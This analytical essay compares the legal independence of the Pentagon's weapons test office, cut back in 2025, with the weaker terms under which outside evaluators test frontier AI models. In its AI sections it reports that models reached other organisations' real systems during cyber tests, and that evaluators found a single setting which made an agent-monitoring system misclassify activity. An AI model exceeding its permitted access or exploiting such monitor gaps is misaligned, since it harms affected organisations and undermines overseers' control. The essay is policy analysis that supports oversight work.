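In 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the test office, which gives him a second opinion, to keep about a third of its civilian posts and none of its contractors. He did not ask Congress to change sections 139 and 4171, and he told the office to keep obeying them. The episode shows how far the law protects the office's independence from a Secretary who wants to shrink it.

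### The memo of 27 May 2025

Hegseth gave five orders in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025).

1. The office had to stop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require.
2. It had to carry out its "core statutory function" with 30 civilians and 15 military staff, a size that an internal study had recommended. Only one of the civilians could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of the civil service.
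3. All other civilians would receive layoff notices within seven days and go on leave. The office's existing senior executives would go on leave at once.
4. The Under Secretary for acquisition would have contracting officers end all contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.
5. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, would perform the duties of the Director.

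Hegseth could issue the fifth order because the post was empty. Douglas Schmidt, the previous Director, had left in January, so the President had no removal to explain to Congress. Quade knew the work well, but he came from a service whose tests the office oversees.

The fourth order fits awkwardly with the independence clause because it told the Under Secretary for acquisition, one of the officials from whom the Director must be independent, to end the contracts of the Director's outside analysts. The order was probably lawful because it came from the Secretary, and Section 139 does not clearly stop an acquisition official from carrying out such an order.

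### The reasons Hegseth gave

The memo said a "comprehensive internal review" had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. At a hearing in June, according to Kirby's magazine feature *Test subject*, Hegseth blamed the office for its part in "years and years of delays". He said the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff had helped identify the problem. The services know where their programs are delayed, but they also own the weapons the office judges. The independent assessment of 2011 and GAO's review of 2015 had found only limited support for the services' complaints about delays.

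Hegseth did not publish the review. Senator Warren asked for it, and Quade replied on 5 August 2025 but supplied no analysis, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). He confirmed that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, had taken part in the review.

The memo also promised savings of more than $300 million a year, which would leave less than $49 million of the office's 2025 budget. The loss of 59 civilian posts would account for only about $18 million of the savings, even if each post had cost a generous $300,000 a year. The rest had to come from contractors, tests and the other programs the office pays for. Very little of the savings appeared in the 2026 budget, but the 2027 request comes much closer to the memo's target.

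Some former officials thought the office needed reform. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research until 2025, told Kirby that it should help the services with their work instead of grading it, and that adversaries would field weapons faster if the Pentagon kept so many layers of testing. Nickolas Guertin, Director from 2021 to 2023, also wanted the office involved earlier, but he said it was already moving that way. Schmidt warned against expecting simulations to replace the lost staff, because making them realistic would probably cost more than the staff had. Earlier involvement would take more staff time on each program, which would be difficult after a cut of this size.

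CBS News reported that Robert Behler, Director during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do the work the law requires, especially the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. A former senior defense official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* was less worried. The services run the tests and write the first evaluations, the official said, so a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe. A change in the standards for testing would be more serious, and the memo did not appear to make one. Seven months later, however, Congress created the alternative pathway, which exempts some programs from the initial operational test.

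### The claim of retaliation

Several unnamed officials told CNN's Bertrand that the cuts were linked to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States (*Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*). Trump put the plan's cost at $175 billion, and it may include more than 100 separate programs.

By their account, the test office circulated a memo at the end of April 2025 that put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Days later DOGE asked for a meeting. Its representatives seemed surprised that the law required so much of the office's work. Elon Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a role in Golden Dome at the time. About a month after the memo, the staff learned that most of them would lose their jobs. One defense official believed the administration feared what the testers might find. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed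 Services Committee, said the decision "appears retaliatory".

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the cut had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Hegseth told Senator Mark Kelly in June that the concerns were not specific to that program.

The claim of retaliation is plausible but unproven. It rests on the order of events and one official's belief about other people's motives. That official spoke of the test office as "we" and so probably had a stake in the matter. The cuts also fit Hegseth's wider policy. Military Times (2026) reported that in November 2025 he announced an overhaul of weapons buying and said speed of delivery was now the "organizing principle". A Secretary with those views might have cut the office even without Golden Dome.

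Proof that the Secretary cut the Director's staff for a bad reason would not necessarily have given Congress a legal remedy. Section 139 does not forbid such cuts or require the Secretary to explain them.

### How many posts went

GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office before the memo, just after it and in January 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
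|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The Cyber Assessment Program, which examines how well military forces and networks withstand cyberattack, lost five of its ten posts and then regained four. Land warfare regained one of the 15 it had lost. The office, now half its old size, favoured cyber and space and had very few people to assess armoured vehicles and other ground weapons.

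Other accounts of the cut start from different numbers because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people then working in the office, 82 of them civilians. GAO's table counts posts, filled or not, and leaves out military staff. CBS News gave 118 civilian employees. Military Times and a letter from the Office of Senator Warren both took the number of authorised civilian posts, 126, from GAO's audit, and neither explained why it differs from the 89 in GAO's own table. The cut in civilians was 63 percent on the lowest of these counts and 76 percent on the highest. Headlines that Hegseth had halved the office were based on comparing all 94 people with the 45 civilians and service members he meant to keep.

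The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, and in November a stopgap funding law paused layoffs across the government. The number of civilian posts had already risen back to 45 by September, according to Military Times. It was still 45 in January, so most of the recovery seems to have come before Congress passed its protections in December.

Because of Hegseth's limit on senior executives, the office also replaced its deputy directors, who had belonged to the Senior Executive Service and ranked roughly with two-star generals. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, took on the deputy role as a second job, with no power to supervise anyone. GAO found that the old deputies had put the office on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. They had also kept the office running when administrations and Directors changed,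 including during the months when the Director's post was empty.

### The shorter oversight list

The office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs each year from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, a drop of 35 percent. In May 2025 a source familiar with the office had speculated that the Pentagon might use the staff cuts to get away with a shorter list, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025).

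GAO found several reasons for removing programs, so the fall does not show that the office abandoned 92 of them for lack of staff. Some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The last reason is the hardest to assess, because an office with a third of its staff has an obvious motive to decide that oversight is unnecessary.

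Warren's 2025 letter gives another count. Quade told her on 5 August that the list had 251 programs, but two days later the office posted a list with 94 fewer, which would leave 157, or 16 below GAO's figure. The letter describes a public list on one day, which may omit classified programs, while GAO used the office's own totals for each fiscal year. The posted list was dated 31 July, so Quade's figure was probably out of date when he sent it. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who also signed the letter, suspected that he had misled them on purpose, but staff in one part of the shrinking office may not have known what staff in another part were doing.

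The programs removed included the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, meant to supplement or replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet. The Army was trying to speed up the aircraft program before testing was complete. The office also dropped several missile-warning programs that could feed data to Golden Dome, including the Upgraded Early Warning Radar. Warren's office valued the new weapons removed at $74.5 billion or more.

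A major defense acquisition program remains subject to section 4171 even if it is removed from the list. Other programs are less protected because the Director can drop them without anyone's permission. Middle-tier programs are the clearest example. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but the list still included only 15 in February 2026.

### What the auditors found

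GAO carried out its audit between January and June 2026 and concluded that the cuts had streamlined some of the office's processes and reduced its capacity to oversee tests. The overstretched action officers reported a particular gap in electronic warfare and thought the loss of expertise increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults.

The action officers had lost colleagues and had reason to want them back, so their opinion of the risk is not neutral. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed because of the cuts. This is unsurprising, since the audit ended only 13 months after the memo and a fault that testers miss may take years to appear in service.

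The evidence of disruption is firmer. When the Pentagon stopped work on the IDA contract, the office lost access to test data for about two months, while the remaining staff were trying to take over their colleagues' programs and needed the old data most. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. Neither loss clearly sped up testing.

GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the Director has enough authority over the office's staffing and the grade of its leaders. In 2025 the Secretary set the number and mix of staff and the deadline for the cuts.

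### The missing reports

By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. On 12 August, Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth, asking him to explain by 26 August what analysis lay behind the decision and when the reports would return. On 31 August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that congressional leaders were demanding answers.

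Security is a weak explanation for removing these documents. Officials had already cleared them for the public, and any foreign intelligence service that wanted them had years to download them. The argument that the reports reveal more when read together would not explain why the Pentagon left them up for so long. The removal mainly hurts American readers, such as journalists, researchers and the staff of members of Congress who don't sit on the defense committees.

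The letter told Hegseth to restore the reports and "meet the statutory requirements" of section 139, but a separate law on posting reports, which POGO cited, supports a better legal argument.

### How Congress responded

Republicans as well as Democrats objected to the cuts. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they would amount to a "reversal of congressional policy". Capaccio reports in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth* that Representative Ken Calvert, the Republican in charge of the House's defense spending bill, called the decision surprising.

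Congress responded in two ways in the defense act of December 2025. Section 219, reprinted in the U.S. Code, requires the Director's annual report to assess the command and control architecture for homeland missile defense, the Joint Fires Network and the Cryptographic Modernization Program. That architecture is central to a shield like Golden Dome, so the Director must now report on at least that part of the project even if Golden Dome leaves the oversight list. But if the Pentagon puts any of the three on the software pathway, the Director must assess it under the alternative testing rules, which do not let the Director insist on a particular test.

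Section 904 added the duty to request enough money for the office. It also protects seven programs until 30 September 2027:

- the Cyber Assessment Program
- the Center for Countermeasures
- the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity
- the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness Program
- the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program
- the Joint Test and Evaluation Program
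- the Test and Evaluation Transformation Program

Until then the Secretary may not close, merge or transfer any of them, or do anything else that would reduce their "scope or effectiveness". He must also give the Director enough money and people to maintain them. He can waive the ban for a particular program by sending the defense committees a plan and waiting 30 days. The committees do not have to approve the plan, so they would need to act within those 30 days to stop it. The Secretary must grant the waiver "acting through" the Director. On a natural reading, this means the Director has to take part and so has some power to resist, though the President could dismiss a Director who did.

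Section 904 took effect after the cuts and does not require the Pentagon to reverse them. If it protects the Cyber Assessment Program as it stood in December 2025, the baseline is probably nine posts, not ten. The section does not cover the air, naval and land warfare staff, who do most of the work on individual weapons and lost more of their posts.

In a statement added to the defense spending bill in January 2026, the appropriations committees criticised the staff cuts and told Hegseth to report on their effects within 60 days of the bill becoming law. The report was to include a detailed plan for meeting the requirements for independent testing. The statement was not legally binding. The Pentagon had not delivered the report by May, and GAO noted in June that the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

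The House Armed Services Committee made a more specific proposal in its defense bill for fiscal 2027. Section 212, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the Director a "sufficient number" of deputy directors, all from the Senior Executive Service. It would override Hegseth's limit of one senior executive and restore deputies who can supervise staff and argue with generals as near equals. The bill does not define "sufficient", so a Secretary might decide that two deputies are enough, but he could not give the job to a junior official.

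The House passed its defense bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. A Senate vote to begin debate on that chamber's bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, MeriTalk reported. Section 212 can become law only if it survives negotiations between the two chambers and the President signs the result.

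### Which protections held

The rules on test plans and full production proved the most durable. The Secretary could not suspend them by memo, and he did not try. The exemptions of December 2025 required an act of Congress.

The same rules become a problem when the office is short of people, because a program cannot proceed without the office's approval. If the staff read each test plan as carefully as before, approvals will take longer and the cuts will cause the delays they were meant to prevent. To keep to the old pace, the staff will have to read less carefully. Program managers will usually prefer this, and it may look like greater efficiency from outside.

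The law's general requirement for sufficient staff did not stop the layoffs, and the Director's right to see any record in the department was of limited use while the office could not reach its data at IDA. The separate budget line worked better, because Congress could see the proposed cut for 2026 and add money. But more money did not by itself restore the posts, since the Secretary controls how many people the office may employ.

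Congress learned the most from GAO, which reviewed the office's staffing data and interviewed its officials because a Senate committee report had called for an audit. Warren and Norcross, writing to the Secretary as individual members, asked many of the same questions and got few answers. A committee could use its right to information about testing to ask the Director which dropped programs still lack an approved plan, though the Pentagon might argue that the right does not cover questions about layoffs.

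## How independent today's evaluators of AI cyber capability are

Hegseth could shrink the test office in 2025, but only Congress could let a major weapon skip its operational test. The people who test AI models for hacking ability have much less legal backing, and most work under agreements with the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe these agreements as one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see. They also say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any work that uses non-public information.

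Under their own safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide whether an outside test happens at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's framework as providing for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as providing for them "when available and feasible". Some contributors to the paper work for evaluators, who would gain from better terms, but the quoted wording comes from the developers' own policies.

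### The government testers

The United States tests frontier models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government chooses the centre's head and funds its work, so no developer can cut its budget. But companies have shared their models and information with it voluntarily, which gives them a say in what it can test before release.

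The centre's independence from its own government is also in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

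The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks.

Two former officials described the reporting line, speaking anonymously to protect current staff. Their account does not show that anyone has changed a finding. Critics fear that the White House could tone down the centre's results to please the industry, while others think a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money. The history of the test office lends some support to the second view. Its Director works for the Secretary of Defense, a political appointee, and Krings's verdict on the Sergeant York mattered because Weinberger listened to him.

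But Congress and the Secretary receive identical reports from the Director. An informal arrangement with the White House offers nothing comparable. If an aide asked by phone for a milder conclusion about a model's hacking ability, a committee might have no document to request. And if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell that its conclusions have become milder.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, less than a tenth of the amount requested for the Pentagon's test office for 2027, even after that request was reduced. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has about eight times as much funding as CAISI, according to the Associated Press. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget. The British government set it up without a statute, and it has relied on developers agreeing to let it test models before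 release.

The British institute still publishes its findings. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, a finding developers would not have chosen to publicize. The detailed terms of its testing agreements are harder to find, so outsiders cannot easily tell how long it gets with a new model or what a company may ask it to leave out.

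### Nonprofits and companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI agents can do on their own and assesses risks inside the companies that build them. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. In August METR announced that it had secured funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about seven times CAISI's annual allocation, although the commitments may cover several years.

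METR has the best-documented access of any outside evaluator, but much of its recent work is not cyber evaluation in the narrow sense. It has examined whether developers can monitor their own AI agents and how fast AI is speeding up the developers' research. Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which also have agreements with OpenAI, mostly study alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. The public therefore knows more about the terms for this kind of work than about the terms on which outsiders test a model's ability to break into computers.

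Developers buy some of their cyber testing from security companies such as Irregular, usually under private contracts. The best-documented commercial arrangement is between Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced it in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. The table compares this arrangement with the government centres and two nonprofits.

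| Evaluator | Who chooses its people | Who pays | Who grants access | Who sets the timing | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US government | US government | Developers, voluntarily | Unclear | US government; reports stopped by August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Developers, by agreement | Unclear | The institute; developers' rights unclear |
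| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR's donors | Anthropic | Continuing arrangement | METR, after redactions by Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI | Six weeks, agreed in advance | Transluce, after redactions by OpenAI |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | No agreed standard yet |

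### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an online connection. They could send the model tasks and read its answers but could not see how the company used or supervised it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access closer to an employee's, usually in the company's offices.

Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own AI agents, and found several flaws the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would very probably have missed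 this flaw. That is good evidence for letting evaluators inside, but one person's three-week test of part of one system could not show much about the rest.

METR also ran a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. Internal models matter because a developer may use a new model on its own network long before selling it.

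In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated that case at OpenAI in July and August, working on site for six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The first set of transcripts had gaps, so they asked OpenAI for a fuller one.

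Section 139 lets the Director of the test office decide which Defense Department records to review. The investigators at OpenAI had to request access from the company they were investigating, which controlled the evidence. Some limits were understandable, since OpenAI was still dealing with a security breach and the investigators were outsiders. But six days of restricted access is a weak basis for ruling out wrongdoing that the company did not disclose.

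OpenAI later allowed a longer visit. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

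Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

These terms had their first big test three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

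METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR thought was open to several interpretations.

Anthropic had a plausible reason for the cuts, since competitors would like to know exactly how it speeds up its research. But a Secretary of Defense cannot cut the Director's reports in this way. Anthropic's arrangement gives the company power over the text and does not guarantee the complete version to any outside body like the committees of Congress.

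The assessment exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its evaluator. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup of more than two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two. METR could point out the omission only because it had read the private version.

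METR had also published unwelcome findings before it received this access. In May, METR (2026) released a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from AI models that automate research, judging that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes, METR updated its review and published both versions with an explanation of the differences.

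*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Before the October terms came out, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

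The objection about revocation is correct as far as the public terms go, and the comparison with banks strengthens it, because a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners. But this does not make METR's work worthless, since a company that removes an evaluator after a critical report has to explain itself to journalists and customers. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical findings of March and May. This example covers one company over seven months and shows only that publishing criticism did not immediately end the relationship.

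### OpenAI's terms of November 2026

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication. Delay is sometimes sensible, because a company that learns of a weakness in its defenses needs time to fix it before attackers read about it. But a report published months after a model's release cannot affect that release, whereas the test office's report has to reach Congress before full production.

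Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of one agreement. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. They will see the models' raw reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce may publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

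OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A weapon's program manager has no such say over the Navy's testers. Approval by the inspected party can be proper. Charnock and colleagues point out that countries must consent to the individual inspectors who check their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could use a security check to exclude a stubborn evaluator. If Transluce published the number of people OpenAI rejected, outsiders would have some idea of whether that was happening.

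Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, so the public would not learn from the report if Transluce found that an unreleased model behaved much worse than the released ones. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. The committee is separate from the company's executives but belongs to the same organisation, whereas Congress, which receives the Director's findings on weapons, does not answer to the Pentagon.

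Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine human control. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

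Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, which is often wrong, but it also gives the company control over evidence that employees are best placed to supply.

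Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management would therefore have to let management know about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

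OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The program falls short of Altman's promise, which is the standard some of the criticism applies, but it improves on what most evaluators had a year earlier. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

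Before the announcement, OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. His role doesn't show why OpenAI fired him, but outside evaluators need insiders who will find the right records for them, and other employees may now be more wary of helping them.

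### How a developer can put pressure on an evaluation

A developer can influence an evaluation without asking anyone to change a conclusion. It can decide how much access and time evaluators get and which version of the model they test. It can also influence the evaluation through money, shares or the right to edit the report.

Access is the most powerful of these, because an evaluator who loses it can no longer do the work. There is no well-documented public case of a frontier developer cutting off an evaluator over a bad result. That is weak evidence that it does not happen, since an evaluator hoping to return has a reason to keep quiet, and a developer can let an agreement expire. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings came out, in which case the public might never know that an evaluation had taken place.

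The prospect of more access can have a similar effect. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the second assessment. This does not mean that Transluce will soften its findings. By contrast, a Pentagon Director who criticises a missile does not need the program office's goodwill to test the next one.

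Evaluators with short test windows can miss cyberattacks that a model completes only occasionally. Suppose a model breaks into a mock company network on one attempt in 20, and the attempts are independent. The chance that an evaluator sees at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With ten attempts the chance is 40 percent, so the evaluator will more often than not report that the model failed. Reaching a 90 percent chance takes 45 attempts, which a criminal group could make in a few weeks with a stolen credit card.

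Evaluators can run several attempts at once if the developer allows enough use of the model. One company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside evaluators had higher limits than the public but still faced caps, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. A low cap can restrict the number of attempts just as a short deadline can. Developers rarely publish the dates, caps and number of attempts together, so readers usually cannot tell whether a reported failure means much. Engineers may also leave little time for testing because they are rushing to finish a model, not because they want to hide a result.

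The version of the model can change the result even more. Developers train public models to refuse many requests for help with hacking. An evaluator who tests such a model learns how well the refusals work but may underestimate what the model could do if someone removed them. Some developers supply versions without the usual safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues cite evaluations that used them, by METR and by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. A developer might instead supply an early version that is weaker than the one it later releases, or hide the model's reasoning, which can show whether the model nearly succeeded. There is no clear public evidence that a developer has done this to get a better result, but an evaluator who receives only one version can do little to check.

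Developers can also learn from watching an evaluator work. Two of the companies told the Future of Life Institute whether they keep evaluators' exchanges with a model. One said it would ask the evaluators for permission to keep them, and the other said it could avoid keeping them on request, though not always before a model's release. A company that keeps the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, making the model look safer or more capable than it is.

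Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, which creates a conflict of interest. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that there is no settled system for providing it.

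The admission is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Unlike a weapon's program manager, who pays for a test but cannot choose the tester, Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the work, while a small firm might not be, but it also has a wider business relationship to protect. Transluce avoids most of this problem at OpenAI by taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

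Owning shares in a developer could distort an evaluator's judgment more than receiving fees from it. A shareholder loses money if a bad finding delays a valuable model. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither policy lets the public see what individual evaluators own.

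A possible takeover raises a similar problem. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, a company that may receive another offer has a reason to keep a potential buyer happy. OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's work, so the arrangement looks more like technical help than an outside check.

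The right to redact has affected some reports much more than others. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the report, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of assurances from OpenAI. He said the removals had not affected the conclusions or tone. METR made a similar statement about its pilot with four developers, except where the report noted otherwise. The November assessment of Anthropic lost most of its evidence to redaction, but its subject was unusually sensitive, so the difference does not prove that developers are becoming more secretive.

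Developers also have legitimate reasons for some restrictions, because an evaluator that holds a model capable of breaking into computers, or a list of unfixed flaws, is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But a restriction that protects a secret can also prevent embarrassment, and an outsider who sees only the redacted report cannot tell which the developer intended.

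### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking ability was too great a leap for a general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Most people would want a developer to report such an alarming capability before the public could use the model, as Anthropic did.

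Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting the model, which supports its claim that it was worried. But describing a model as too dangerous to sell also attracts attention, and security teams might pay well for such a model. Readers therefore had reason to check for exaggeration as well as concealment.

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, so it also decided who could produce first-hand evidence about it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not establish how much the model improved in practice on existing ways of finding flaws.

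An outsider measuring that improvement would want to know how many serious flaws the model found that ordinary tools had missed, how many of its reports were false alarms, and how much help it needed from human experts. Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen were best placed to know this. They could not publish everything, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Epoch AI could question their interpretation of the published results but could not order a new test or inspect the failures they had left out.

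In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders could then run their own tests, but on some tasks they might have been measuring the weaker model.

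## Whether the precedent carries over to AI

Anthropic could choose who tested Mythos and on what terms, a choice that a weapon's program manager does not have. It is tempting to conclude that AI evaluators need a law like the one that protects the Director, but that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The builder has a stake in the result and some control over the test.
2. This distorts what decision-makers learn.
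3. Legal independence for the tester reduces the distortion.
4. The conditions that let legal independence work for weapons exist for AI, or Congress and the developers could create them.

Published work on AI evaluation supports parts of this argument, usually by comparing developers with banks, nuclear plants or companies that hire auditors. The comparison with weapons testing and the judgments below on how well each premise holds are inferences from the test office's record.

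### The developer's stake and control

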